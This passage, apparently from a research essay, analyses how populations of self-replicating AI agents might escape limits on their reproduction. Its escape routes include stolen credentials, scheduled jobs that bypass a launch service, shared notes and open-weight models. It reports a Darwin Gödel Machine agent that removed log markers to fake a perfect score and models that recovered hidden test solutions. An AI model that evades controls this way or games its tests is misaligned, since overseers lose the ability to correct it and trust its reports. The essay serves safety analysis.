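Eiben and colleagues concede that evolving robots might get around these controls. They consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre, but to prevent it they propose making every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control, much as biologists engineer microbes to need a supplied nutrient. A more realistic danger is that robots stop sharing data about what they do. A mandatory recorder, like an aircraft's black box, would partly solve this. Designers might also give robots an aversion to reproducing on their own, but the centre would have to check every newborn for it, because evolution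 could remove it.

The last way robots might escape control is by winning people's affection. They might evolve big eyes, appealing sounds or other features that people find lovable. Someone fond of such a robot might give it extra energy, let it reproduce, or refuse to use the kill switch. Eiben and colleagues offer no technical remedy for this, and they add that people who come to see evolved robots as a form of life may object to the kill switch on moral grounds. A language-model agent could exploit people's fondness without a body, by asking them for help.

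Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, likewise propose to "gate replication" of AI systems. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues justify early regulation with the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a good argument for controlling replication before a disaster, but it is not evidence that absolute control is possible or cost-effective.

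Reproduction is much harder to control in software agents than in robots, because any sufficiently powerful computer can serve as a reproduction centre. A company can come fairly close to controlling it on its own servers by letting only one launch service start agents. Rana and Singh propose thresholds that would help auditors test such an arrangement, including that agents do not acquire cloud resources autonomously or deploy themselves without supervision.

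### Approvals and the mean offspring number

Someone still has to decide which requests the launch service grants. Whether the lineage grows depends on its mean offspring number, m, which is the average number of direct successors each agent leaves. If m stays the same, one founder has on average mⁿ descendants in generation n. When m is below one, the lineage dies out, and its expected total size, counting the founder, is

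1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

When m is above one, this sum grows without limit. The lineage may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it keeps growing. The same threshold determines whether a disease outbreak can become an epidemic.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, applied this to agents that need permission to start others. If each agent asks to start b others, and the approver grants each request independently with probability p, then each agent starts m = bp others on average. Unlimited growth becomes possible once p exceeds 1/b.

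Suppose each coding agent asks to start five others, which puts the threshold at 20 per cent. If the approver grants 15 per cent of requests, m, the average number of new agents each agent starts, is 0.75, and the expected total is four agents per founder, including the founder. Refusing three requests in four is too lenient in this case, because m is then 1.25. About 55 per cent of founders have lineages that die out, but the other lineages grow without limit, and the average founder has 87 descendants in the twentieth generation.

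The threshold in Takashita's simulations matches the formula's. With eight requests per agent, no population reached 100,000 agents when m was 0.9, but 21 per cent did when it was 1.1. At m = 3, the populations that reached that size took a median of 11 generations. Takashita concludes that denial is "unnecessary" below the threshold and "insufficient" above it. The first part is misleading. Although no single denial is decisive, the overall share of requests denied is, because it keeps the approval rate low.

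The approver controls the approval rate but not the number of requests. At 15 per cent approval, a variant of the coding agent that made seven requests instead of five would average 1.05 offspring. Its lineage could then grow even though the approval rate had not changed, so the launch service should also limit how many requests each agent may make.

A population of agents can also grow while the average approval rate looks safe. Suppose the approver grants 5 per cent of requests for documentation work and 25 per cent of those for testing. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 15 per cent, but testing agents that start only other testing agents have a mean offspring number of 1.25. Takashita's formula also assumes that approvals are independent, which is false if the approver remembers earlier refusals.

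The number of escaped agents can keep rising even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, because more may keep escaping. Cadotte models an authorised population that grows while producing a few unauthorised copies. Suppose 1,000 authorised agents increase by 10 per cent per generation, one in a thousand produces an unauthorised copy each generation, and each unauthorised agent leaves half a successor on average. After 50 generations there are about 196 unauthorised agents, and their number keeps rising by 10 per cent per generation. If the authorised population stayed at 1,000, the number of unauthorised agents would level off at two. Controlling unauthorised agents therefore also requires limits on authorised ones.

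Changing the rules from time to time can have a similar effect. Cadotte gives an example of two rules that each drive a population to extinction but double it every generation when they alternate. Suppose each generation lasts half a day. By day, every agent on the company's own servers may start two agents in a rented cloud, while cloud agents may start none. At night the permissions switch. Either rule on its own would end the lineage after one round of copying, so an assessor who tested them separately would approve both, but alternating them lets every generation reproduce.

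### A fixed total

A budget for the total number of agents that a lineage may ever start avoids most of these problems. In Takashita's simulations, populations with a mean offspring number of two escaped, meaning they reached 100,000 agents, 90 per cent of the time. A cap of 4,096 activations prevented this in every trial, necessarily, because 4,096 activations cannot produce 100,000 agents. The limit holds whatever the mean offspring number is, so nobody has to estimate how many requests agents will make or how persuasive those requests will be.

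A budget also limits how far a lineage can evolve. If each successor had an independent one-in-a-million chance of gaining some dangerous ability, 4,096 successors would give the lineage a 0.4 per cent chance. This protection requires a budget that does not refill when agents stop running. Tierra's memory refilled in this way, so its limit never capped the total number of variants.

The whole lineage must also share a single counter. If every agent had its own allowance of ten starts, the lineage could grow tenfold each generation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal design in which each copy has its own registration and has permissions no broader than those of the agent that created it, while separate rules set ceilings for all the copies together. These collective rules are necessary because no instrument for a single copy measures the copies' combined activity.

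The main drawback is that a growing lineage uses up its budget quickly. With a mean offspring number of two, a founder and its descendants total 4,095 on average by the eleventh generation. After that, the company cannot start agents for legitimate work unless someone raises the cap. An operator who raises the cap whenever agents reach it is back to approving a stream of requests, so the approval rate matters again.

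### Ingredients an agent cannot make for itself

The launch service can count only the agents that start through it. An agent that escapes still needs a computer to run on, and often money and access to a hosted model. These resources are the digital counterparts of the controlled ingredient that Eiben and colleagues proposed for robots. Controlling a resource limits the number of agents only if each new agent uses some of it up. Money and computing time get used up, but an agent can pass the same password to a thousand successors.

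Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a lineage of servers that depends on money. The servers share freely licensed media and hold Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, each one checks whether to extend its lease and whether it can afford to rent and set up a child server, which receives 40 per cent of the parent's remaining Bitcoin. The servers follow fixed rules, without a language model, and the only inherited trait that mutates is the size of the reserve a server must keep after reproducing. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the actual server code on a private Bitcoin network with a simulated server market.

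With €10,000 and no income, the lineage grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last server expired on day 153. At €98 per server per month, the €10,000 paid for about 102 months of server time in total, however many servers the lineage ran at once.

With continuing income, the lineage recorded 268 births in 510 days and was still running at the end. Dogariu and Pouwelse had to keep it small enough for their own computer, so they suspended payments when 60 servers were alive and resumed them when the number fell to 40. After its initial growth, the lineage stayed between roughly 40 and 80 servers. Controlling one resource that agents depend on can therefore limit their population without anyone acting on the agents directly. Suspending payments did not remove the differences on which selection acts, since servers that kept smaller reserves reproduced about 50 per cent faster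 while income lasted. However, there is only weak evidence of a lasting shift towards smaller reserves, because servers with small and large reserves were about equally common on day 450. The simulated income was also far higher than such servers could realistically earn, so the experiment does not show that they could support themselves.

The researchers controlled all the money in the simulation, but an agent outside it could earn money, steal it or receive it from a sympathiser, and Bitcoin payments don't need a bank's approval. Limiting money therefore works well for an agent that spends from an account its operator controls, but poorly for one that can open its own accounts.

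Computing power is more fundamental because every agent has to run somewhere. Large models need scarce hardware, so the companies that rent it out have some control over who can use it. But an agent that breaks into machines doesn't need to rent them. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran its model on computers it had infected. If an agent spreads to household devices, there is no central way to shut them all off. As smaller models improve, more computers can run a capable agent.

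Credentials are easier to withdraw than anything else an agent depends on. If the coding agent rents its model, it stops working as soon as the provider cancels its key. Takashita had a commercial coding agent list its 143 tools and classify what they could do. One of them, a command line, could still produce five of the ten kinds of effect if an operator removed every other tool meant for those five, which included starting ordinary processes and using the network. The command line could not start another agent because it lacked the necessary credential, so the missing credential gave protection that a ban on named tools could not.

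This evidence comes from one session and relies on the agent's own reading of its tool descriptions. It also suggests how the protection could fail: the command line could still read secrets stored in its environment, so the agent could have read any key left there. With a stolen key, or with a downloaded model and a computer able to run it, the agent might use the same command line to start another agent without going through the platform.

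A provider can make credentials behave more like a nutrient by issuing a separate one to each agent and letting it expire within a day. A lineage then lasts only as long as someone keeps renewing its credentials, and unusual use of a key would expose an agent that shared it with successors. This gives great power to whoever issues the credentials or breaks into the issuing system. The servers of Dogariu and Pouwelse had a comparable weakness. Each checked a central code repository every minute and installed any update without verifying a signature. Whoever controlled that repository could have stopped the whole lineage with one change, or taken it over.

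Short-lived individual credentials are probably the most practical of these limits for agents that need a hosted model, because the provider already has to check each request. These credentials do nothing against an agent that carries an open-weight model. Such an agent depends on the model's parameters, but it can copy them without using them up, and nobody can withdraw them.

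## Why an imperfect limit favours agents that get past it

Limits on agents usually have gaps. A launch service may not cover one way of starting a process, and a memory wipe may miss a file. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that an imperfect measure against an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because the variants that get around it keep reproducing. They compare this to antibiotics, whose widespread use promotes resistance. If they are right, the third premise is doubtful, because an imperfect limit on evolvability would favour the changes that defeat it.

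The objection holds only if some change can free an agent from the limit, successors inherit that change, and the lineage produces enough descendants for it to appear. A descendant with the change is an escape variant. Suppose the coding agent's company restricts how many agents its launch service may start, and one version leaves a note that a scheduled job can start an agent without the service. Successors that read the note can multiply while the other versions remain restricted. Without the restriction, the note would have given them no advantage.

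### The chance of an escape

Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2003), in *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention*, calculated the probability that viruses, bacteria or cancer cells escape a treatment that could eradicate them. They used branching processes, in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring, some of them mutants. In the simplest case, treatment keeps the original type's average number of offspring, m, below one. The original type will then die out, but it may first produce a mutant that escapes the treatment.

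Not counting itself, each founder leaves m/(1 − m) descendants on average. Let u be the chance that a newborn is an escape variant, and s the chance that an escape variant establishes a lasting lineage instead of dying out by bad luck. With N founders, the risk of a lasting escape is approximately

1 − exp(−N × m/(1 − m) × u × s).

The quantity after the minus sign in the exponent is the expected number of successful escapes. *Within-Host Stochastic Emergence Dynamics of Immune-Escape Mutants* applies a formula of the same form to viruses, in which both the supply of mutants and each mutant's chance of establishing itself change as the immune response grows.

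Suppose that 1,000 copies of the coding agent get onto machines outside the company's control, where defenders remove them fast enough to keep m at 0.9. Each founder leaves nine descendants on average, for an expected total of 9,000. If one descendant in 100,000 is an escape variant and 30 per cent of escape variants establish themselves, the expected number of successful escapes is 0.027, and the chance of at least one is about 2.7 per cent. An escape variant needs to leave only about 1.2 successors on average to have that 30 per cent chance of establishing itself.

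If the defenders are slightly slower and m is 0.99, each founder leaves 99 descendants and the risk rises to 26 per cent. Both limits would eventually end the original lineage, so an assessor who checked only that m was below one would approve both. Even at the lower risk of 2.7 per cent per release, fifty independent releases have a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one lasting escape.

These figures are invented, but they show why "bound to" is too strong for any single release. An imperfect limit gives an advantage to variants that can get past it, but such variants might not appear. Tightening the limit also reduces the number of births in which they could arise.

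Some founders may already have the change when the limit takes effect. If one in 100,000 does, the 1,000 founders carry a risk of about 0.3 per cent, even if the limit stops every other agent from reproducing. A stricter limit would not remove this part of the risk.

### When escape takes several changes

Requiring several separate changes reduces the risk enormously. Greener, in *A Deadly Selection*, gives a formula adapted from Iwasa and colleagues for tumour cells that need two changes to survive chemotherapy. Writing a for m/(1 − m), and leaving out large chromosome changes, the expected number of escape variants per founder is

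a(1 + 2a)u².

Both changes can arise in the same birth, which contributes au². Otherwise one arises first, and the descendants of the agent that has it acquire the other. Since either change can come first, this contributes 2a²u². The same reasoning for three changes gives a(1 + 6a + 6a²)u³. With the numbers used above, the risks for 1,000 founders are:

| Changes needed | m = 0.9 | m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
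| One | 2.7 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Two | 1 in 195,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three | 1 in 680 million | 1 in 570,000 |

The table assumes that an agent with only some of the changes has no advantage over the original. If either change alone raised m from 0.9 to 0.99, the risk with two changes would be about ten times higher, or 1 in 19,000. If either change alone raised m above one, the second layer would give no protection, since the lineage could grow after a single change and acquire the other later.

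Greener's full formula also includes large chromosome changes, which give a tumour another way to lose a gene. If these occur ten times as often as ordinary mutations, escape becomes likely with only about a twenty-first as many cells. A language model can likewise make changes much larger than a point mutation. Suppose the company runs a launch service and revokes the credentials of agents it doesn't recognise. Random edits would have to get past these two measures separately, but a language model that understood the company's systems might write one script that started an agent and gave it a valid key. If one newborn in a million had such a script, the risk at m = 0.9 would be 0.27 per cent, more than 500 times the risk with two independent changes.

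Agents could also share what they learn. *Temporal Pattern of the Emergence of a Mutant Virus Escaping Cross-Immunity* identifies independence between lineages as the key assumption behind branching-process calculations of this kind. An agent that had defeated the launch service could leave instructions in a public repository, and an unrelated agent that had defeated the credential check could use them. According to Open Forum, an agent could even predict which functions it needs to survive and then look for code that provides them.

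### Digital organisms that got past a test

In an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, selection overcame a limit on evolution itself. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster and therefore replicated faster. Ofria wanted to separate this benefit from robustness against harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication from speeding up.

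Whenever a new mutant appeared, the system paused, timed how quickly the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so fast replicators passed the test and sped up again in the main population.

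Ofria then drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment's. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the rewarding tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and half of the survivors would then perform the task in the main environment. Repeating the test ten times would have reduced the chance of passing to about one in a thousand. But an organism that performed the task only a tenth of the time would still have passed all ten tests 35 per cent of the time, though it would have gained a smaller advantage.

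Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. The episode supports the objection, because the organisms had no foresight and still evolved past two versions of the test. It also shows that an imperfect limit can be repaired. However, Ofria could observe and delete every organism, and none could leave the simulated world while he worked out what was wrong. People trying to contain agents on other people's computers would have neither advantage.

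GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, got past a more ordinary limit. To prevent runaway computation, its users restricted how much processor time each program could use. Some of the evolved programs slept forever, so they used no processor time and never reached the limit. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the users had written the test, it and all the competing programs received perfect scores.

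These cases are weak evidence of how often limits fail. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so experiments in which a restriction simply worked were unlikely to be included. The stories are better evidence of how limits fail. In each case, the limit acted on a measurement, and evolution changed the measurement without producing the result people wanted.

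### Engineered microbes

Biologists who engineer microbes also have to contain them, and they can measure how often containment fails. US research guidelines use a benchmark of one escape per 100 million organisms. Early kill switches, which make a cell poison itself when it leaves its permitted surroundings, often missed this benchmark because one mutation can disable a toxin gene. Typically, about one cell in a million survived.

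Making a microbe depend on a nutrient not found in nature has worked much better. In 2015, teams led by George Church at Harvard and Farren Isaacs at Yale reported strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that needed a synthetic amino acid to make several essential proteins. Neither team found any escapees in its best strains, using tests that could detect a few per trillion cells. Strains with the dependence built into only one gene escaped more easily.

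Even an escape rate that meets the guideline can be too high for a large population. A litre of dense bacterial culture contains about a trillion cells, so a rate of one in 100 million would leave 10,000 escapees. Populations of agents are likely to be far smaller, so the same rate per birth would be safer. But an agent can look for another computer, model or password, whereas the bacteria cannot make or steal the synthetic amino acid they need.

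### Partial defences and stacked ones

Experiments with bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, test the escape model more directly. In *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations* (2018), Chabas, Lion and colleagues mixed bacteria that had no defence against a phage with bacteria fully protected by a single defence. They varied the protected share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, added about 300 phages to each of 96 replicate populations, and checked a day later for phages that could infect the protected bacteria.

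A limit that only just works is especially likely to produce variants that defeat it. Phages escaped most often when an intermediate share of the bacteria had protection. If few bacteria are protected, phages spread well without escaping, so escape mutations bring little benefit. If nearly all are protected, the original phages reproduce too little to generate many mutants. In the model, the risk from escape usually peaks when each infection by the original phage causes, on average, just one more. If each infection would cause 2.5 others in an unprotected population, that happens when 60 per cent of the bacteria are protected.

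The speed of a limit's rollout therefore matters. *Can breeders prevent pathogen adaptation when selecting for increased resistance* finds a similar "invasion window" in closed livestock populations, and recommends that breeders increase the share of resistant animals faster than escape mutants can develop. Applying a new limit everywhere at once would be safer than extending it to a few servers each month, because a company that did the latter would spend a long time in this window while agents on the remaining servers kept reproducing and producing variants.

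How defenders combine several limits also matters. Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024), in *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, again used phages and bacteria, with 90 per cent of the bacteria protected in every population. In some populations, half the protected bacteria had defence A and half had defence B. In others, all of them had both, which is called pyramiding. Other populations mixed bacteria that had both defences with bacteria that had only one.

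Pyramiding worked best. Phages were least likely to overcome even one defence when every protected bacterium had both. Phages that could overcome both were most common where some bacteria had A and others had B, even though no bacterium there had both. A phage that overcame one defence could immediately infect more bacteria, so it had more descendants, and therefore more chances to overcome the other. Populations that included bacteria with one defence and bacteria with both generally had an intermediate risk, although with one of the two defences the risk was not clearly different from that in the A-and-B mixture.

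A company with two limits should therefore apply both on every server instead of using one on half its servers and the other on the rest. This recommendation holds only if an agent is very unlikely to defeat both at once. Gandon and colleagues mention that a single mutation of large effect might overcome several defences together, and their model leaves out genetic recombination, which can combine mutations from different phages. Those possibilities are the most worrying for agents that design their changes and borrow code.

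### Lessons from drug resistance

The best-known examples of escape come from medicine. A drug kills susceptible bacteria, viruses or tumour cells, so any resistant ones become more common. Combination therapy for HIV has been much more successful than treatment with a single drug, probably because a virus must overcome several drugs at once. Doctors treat malaria with combinations containing artemisinin for the same reason.

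Giving the same drugs one after another can waste much of this advantage. Martin Nowak, who helped develop the escape model, called this "a certain recipe for treatment failure" (quoted in Zimmer, 2013, a New York Times article about targeted cancer drugs). Cells that resist the first drug multiply again, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that some also resist the second. Software defenders likewise often add a new safeguard only after someone has got past the last one. Against an evolving lineage, it would be better to have a second safeguard in place before the first fails.

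A harsher limit may also favour agents that get past it. In *The evolution of drug resistance and the curious orthodoxy of aggressive chemotherapy*, Read, Day and Huijben (2011) challenge the standard advice to manage resistance with aggressive treatment. Such treatment produces fewer new mutants, but it also kills the susceptible competitors of any resistant microbes already present. If agents compete for a limited number of poorly protected machines, removing the ordinary ones could make room for an escape variant. This is a reason to look for escape variants before imposing a harsh limit, but only a weak reason to leave ordinary agents alone, since they may also produce such variants.

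### Strong selection without escape

Some control programmes have operated for decades with little sign of resistance. In the sterile insect technique, workers release huge numbers of laboratory-reared insects, usually sterilised by radiation, to mate with wild ones. Most wild females then have no surviving offspring, so selection strongly favours any female that avoids sterile mates, mates with a sibling or reproduces without mating. Yet Bull (2015), in *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention*, comments that "selection does not imply evolution" and finds few documented failures caused by resistance.

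Bull suggests several explanations. The right mutation may never occur, a shrinking population produces fewer mutations, and insects arriving from untreated areas may swamp local adaptation. Some resistance may also have gone unnoticed, because many programmes failed for other reasons. Still, the record is good evidence that resistance does not quickly defeat every imperfect control.

How easily a population can evolve resistance also depends on how the control works. Insects have no known way to repair the badly broken chromosomes in irradiated sperm, so resistance has to come mainly from changes in mating. Newer methods insert a gene that kills the offspring when active, and a mutation that disables this gene could be enough to defeat them. Likewise, a limit on agents is safer if defeating it would take a long series of steps than if it depends on one setting or file.

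Small, closed populations of agents are even less likely ever to produce an escape variant. With the figures used earlier, a single founder at m = 0.9 has a risk of about 1 in 37,000. A cap of 4,096 agents over a lineage's whole history would keep the risk near 1.2 per cent, even if the lineage would otherwise have grown without limit. These estimates depend on the chance of an escape variant per birth, which nobody has measured for language-model agents. If that chance were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, the capped lineage would have a 71 per cent risk.

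### Boudry's arms race

Boudry accepts much of the objection. He expects agents that reproduce without supervision to be very hard to eliminate once released, because attempts to destroy them would select for those that are harder to destroy. Humans have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. But he disagrees about what would happen next, citing the decades of competition between computer viruses and antivirus software. New viruses may gain a temporary lead, but defenders have repeatedly caught up long before every computer was infected.

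In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. He wants well-behaved AI systems to help hunt those that misbehave, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The published reply by Müller and colleagues does not address his comparison with malware.

The history of malware is evidence that escape need not lead to catastrophe. But it does not support the third premise, because if defenders are fighting agents that are already spreading, the limit has failed. Malware is also an imperfect comparison. People write most new malware, and the viruses that alter their own code mainly change their appearance, so defenders have seldom faced a lineage that improves its own methods. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could already read new security advisories and exploit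 the flaws they described.

Boudry recognises that the contest could end badly if an agent with a slight advantage improved so quickly that nobody could respond in time. He finds this implausible because nothing similar happens in other evolutionary contests. He mentions that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but he expects escaped agents to face capable, well-behaved AI systems instead of less intelligent prey. Defenders would therefore need systems at least roughly as capable as the escaped agents, and time to use them.

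### When the objection holds

The objection is strongest against limits that restrict reproduction but not variation or inheritance. A launch service, a team that removes escaped agents and a restricted supply of credentials all give an advantage to any variant that avoids them, and the agents can still produce such variants. The danger is greatest when the mean number of offspring is only slightly below one, a single change is enough to get past the limit, and many founders start separate lineages.

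Limits on variation are less vulnerable because they also reduce the supply of escape variants. If exact copying reduced the chance of an escape variant from one in 100,000 births to one in a trillion, the 2.7 per cent risk would fall to about one in 370 million. This protection disappears if an agent can alter the program that checks the copies. An agent whose memory is wiped can still discover a way around the limit, but its descendants will not inherit the discovery unless the agent stores it somewhere the wipe does not reach.

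An agent built on a strong model may be able to get past the limit without evolving, by finding a gap in the launch service during a single run. Selection then determines whether the method spreads. For such agents, the chance of escape per birth may be far higher than one in 100,000, and it may rise suddenly when someone connects a better model.

Stacked limits could make the risk from weaker agents very low, even over many releases. At m = 0.9, if agents needed two independent changes to escape, the combined risk over fifty releases would be about 0.03 per cent. But if one newborn in a million could defeat both limits with a single edit, the combined risk would be about 13 per cent.

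## Controlling selection and leaving agents evolvable

A company that limits its agents' evolvability gives up some of their improvement. It could instead let them change freely but control which versions reproduce. The coding agent could then rewrite its tools, notes and code in any way, but the team that reviews ten new versions every Friday would choose the one that continues. This uses the breeder scenario as a safety strategy. The strategy fails if versions reproduce without permission, and when control is imperfect, selection favours versions that can do so. Even a team that fully controlled reproduction might gradually breed agents that are harder to control.

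### How the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds agents

The best-documented example of such breeding takes part of its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with an archive that contains one coding agent. This agent has a frozen language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats five steps:

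1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, fifty more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents then go on to a total of 200 tasks.
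5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, however low its score.

Low-scoring agents are kept because they can have better descendants. The best agent on the SWE-bench benchmark had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python projects, while most tasks in Polyglot, the other benchmark, require writing a single file in one of several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot the rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had developed more precise editing tools, and they now attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the evolution. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of 200 SWE-bench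 tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

Later systems have gone further, and some are harder to breed selectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine found better agents with less computing time by judging parents on their descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task, so a breeder who compares finished versions would see these changes only afterwards. Hyperagents and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits them with gains in several domains.

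### What limiting evolvability costs

Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of their system, which give a rough idea of how much a limit reduces performance. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so agents could get better at programming but not at producing successors. Scores improved early but soon levelled off. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. It made very little progress on SWE-bench because a bad change made later improvements harder.

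Neither restriction stops evolution, since successors still inherit changes. In this experiment, a complete freeze would have left the agent at 20 per cent on SWE-bench, 30 percentage points below the score it reached by evolving. However, programmers had written an open-source agent by hand that did about as well on SWE-bench as the evolved one, so a company that froze its agents could have made up much of the difference by paying people to improve them. This would not always work, because on Polyglot the evolved agent far outperformed Aider, a hand-built agent that its developers had tested against that benchmark for more than a year.

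The early gains in the first restricted version suggest that some limits reduce improvement less than others. A company that needs only a few rounds of improvement might lose little by keeping the procedure that produces successors fixed. Its safety assessments would also stay valid for longer.

Jeff Clune, one of the system's designers, thinks the benefits of self-improving AI justify building it. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune expects such systems to help cure diseases, considers their development inevitable, and wants people who care about safety to do the work. The possible benefits are a good reason to limit agents' evolution in ways that keep most of those benefits, rather than freeze it completely. Inevitability is a weaker reason to build such systems, because even if someone will build them, a company can still choose how far its own agents evolve.

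### Safeguards and gamed tests

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and restricted network access. They could edit their own Python code but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Because the archive recorded every change, the researchers could trace a fault and return to an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

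In a side experiment, however, one agent did game a test. The researchers used the system to try to stop agents from reporting that they had used tools when they had not. A scoring program detected these false reports using special markers in the logs. One descendant removed the markers and received a perfect score without solving the problem.

Tests can also become less reliable when someone connects a stronger model to an agent. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Hyperagents, sometimes recovered the hidden tests and solutions from a project's version history. They found the same leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine and fixed it in both systems. Older models may never have exploited it. If breeders had left the leak in place, they could have been selecting agents for finding answers instead of writing good code.

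### The debate over domestication

In 2023 Hendrycks argued that competition between companies would favour selfish AI systems that try to preserve themselves and gain power. As *The Selfish Machine* explains his argument, altruism evolves under special conditions, such as between relatives or when helping others brings something in return. Hendrycks doubted that these conditions would hold between people and much more capable AIs.

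Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection favours selfishness mainly when it is blind. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated, since developers decide which ones to build on and release. But Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because people also breed fighting dogs and could select AI systems for military attacks.

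They consider whether an intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims, and they answer that such deception presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. But an agent has a reason to conceal any aim its breeders would remove, even an unselfish one. Selection can also produce misleading behaviour in agents that have no aims, as when Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment.

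Boudry and Friederich also point out that an AI directing its own evolution would not select blindly. That may make selfishness less likely, but humans would still lose control of selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that breeding AI differs from breeding animals. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that do not affect people's ability to control which animals reproduce, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. In a passage Boudry quotes, they warn that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect selection for intelligence to make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape control.

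Boudry answers that intelligence does not bring with it a desire to dominate. Chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry also notes that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. This evidence is more relevant, but the higher scores are reassuring only to the extent that the tests detect the behaviour that matters.

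Boudry made a shorter version of this case in a letter to PNAS, published in July 2026 with a reply by Müller and colleagues. They warn that breeders who see only behaviour can miss rare failures, and that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability increases the risk. An agent that does something dangerous in only one task out of a thousand has a 94 per cent chance of getting through 60 test tasks without doing it.

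In a later essay, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for millennia, without knowing any genetics. This fairly answers the claim that breeders need to understand what they breed. But a dog cannot study its breeder's criteria, whereas each parent agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reads its own test logs before designing a successor.

### When control declines as a side effect

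The objection to breeding for intelligence can be made exact. If two traits tend to be inherited together, selection on one also changes the other, an effect that biologists call a correlated response. The multivariate breeder's equation predicts its size:

Δz = Gβ.

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next, and β lists the strength of selection acting directly on each trait. G contains the heritable variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair, which measures how far the inherited parts of two traits rise and fall together. With capability as trait 1 and difficulty of control as trait 2, the equation becomes

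Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance, G₁₂, is 0.3. If the Friday team selects only for capability, β₂ is zero, and each unit of selection raises capability by 1 and difficulty of control by 0.3. After ten rounds of one unit each, capability has risen by 10 and difficulty of control by 3.

The team can prevent this by also selecting against difficulty of control. Setting β₂ to −0.3 keeps that trait constant, and capability then rises by 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 per round, only 9 per cent less than it would otherwise. If the covariance were 0.9, keeping the trait constant would slow progress by 81 per cent.

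This remedy requires the team to measure difficulty of control, and a test may capture it only partly. Suppose the test result has a covariance of 0.3 with capability and 0.5 with actual difficulty of control, and its own variance is 1. Selecting against bad results with a strength of −0.3 keeps the average result constant. Actual difficulty still rises by

0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

per round. After ten rounds it has risen by 1.5, while the test shows no change at all.

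These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the covariance for language-model agents. It could be zero, as the chess comparison suggests, or even negative, since a more capable agent may understand instructions better. But there is some evidence that safety can decline as a side effect of selection. The workflow search by Shao and colleagues selected only for performance, and the resulting system refused far fewer malicious requests. Refusing such requests differs from being easy to control, but breeders would want to preserve both.

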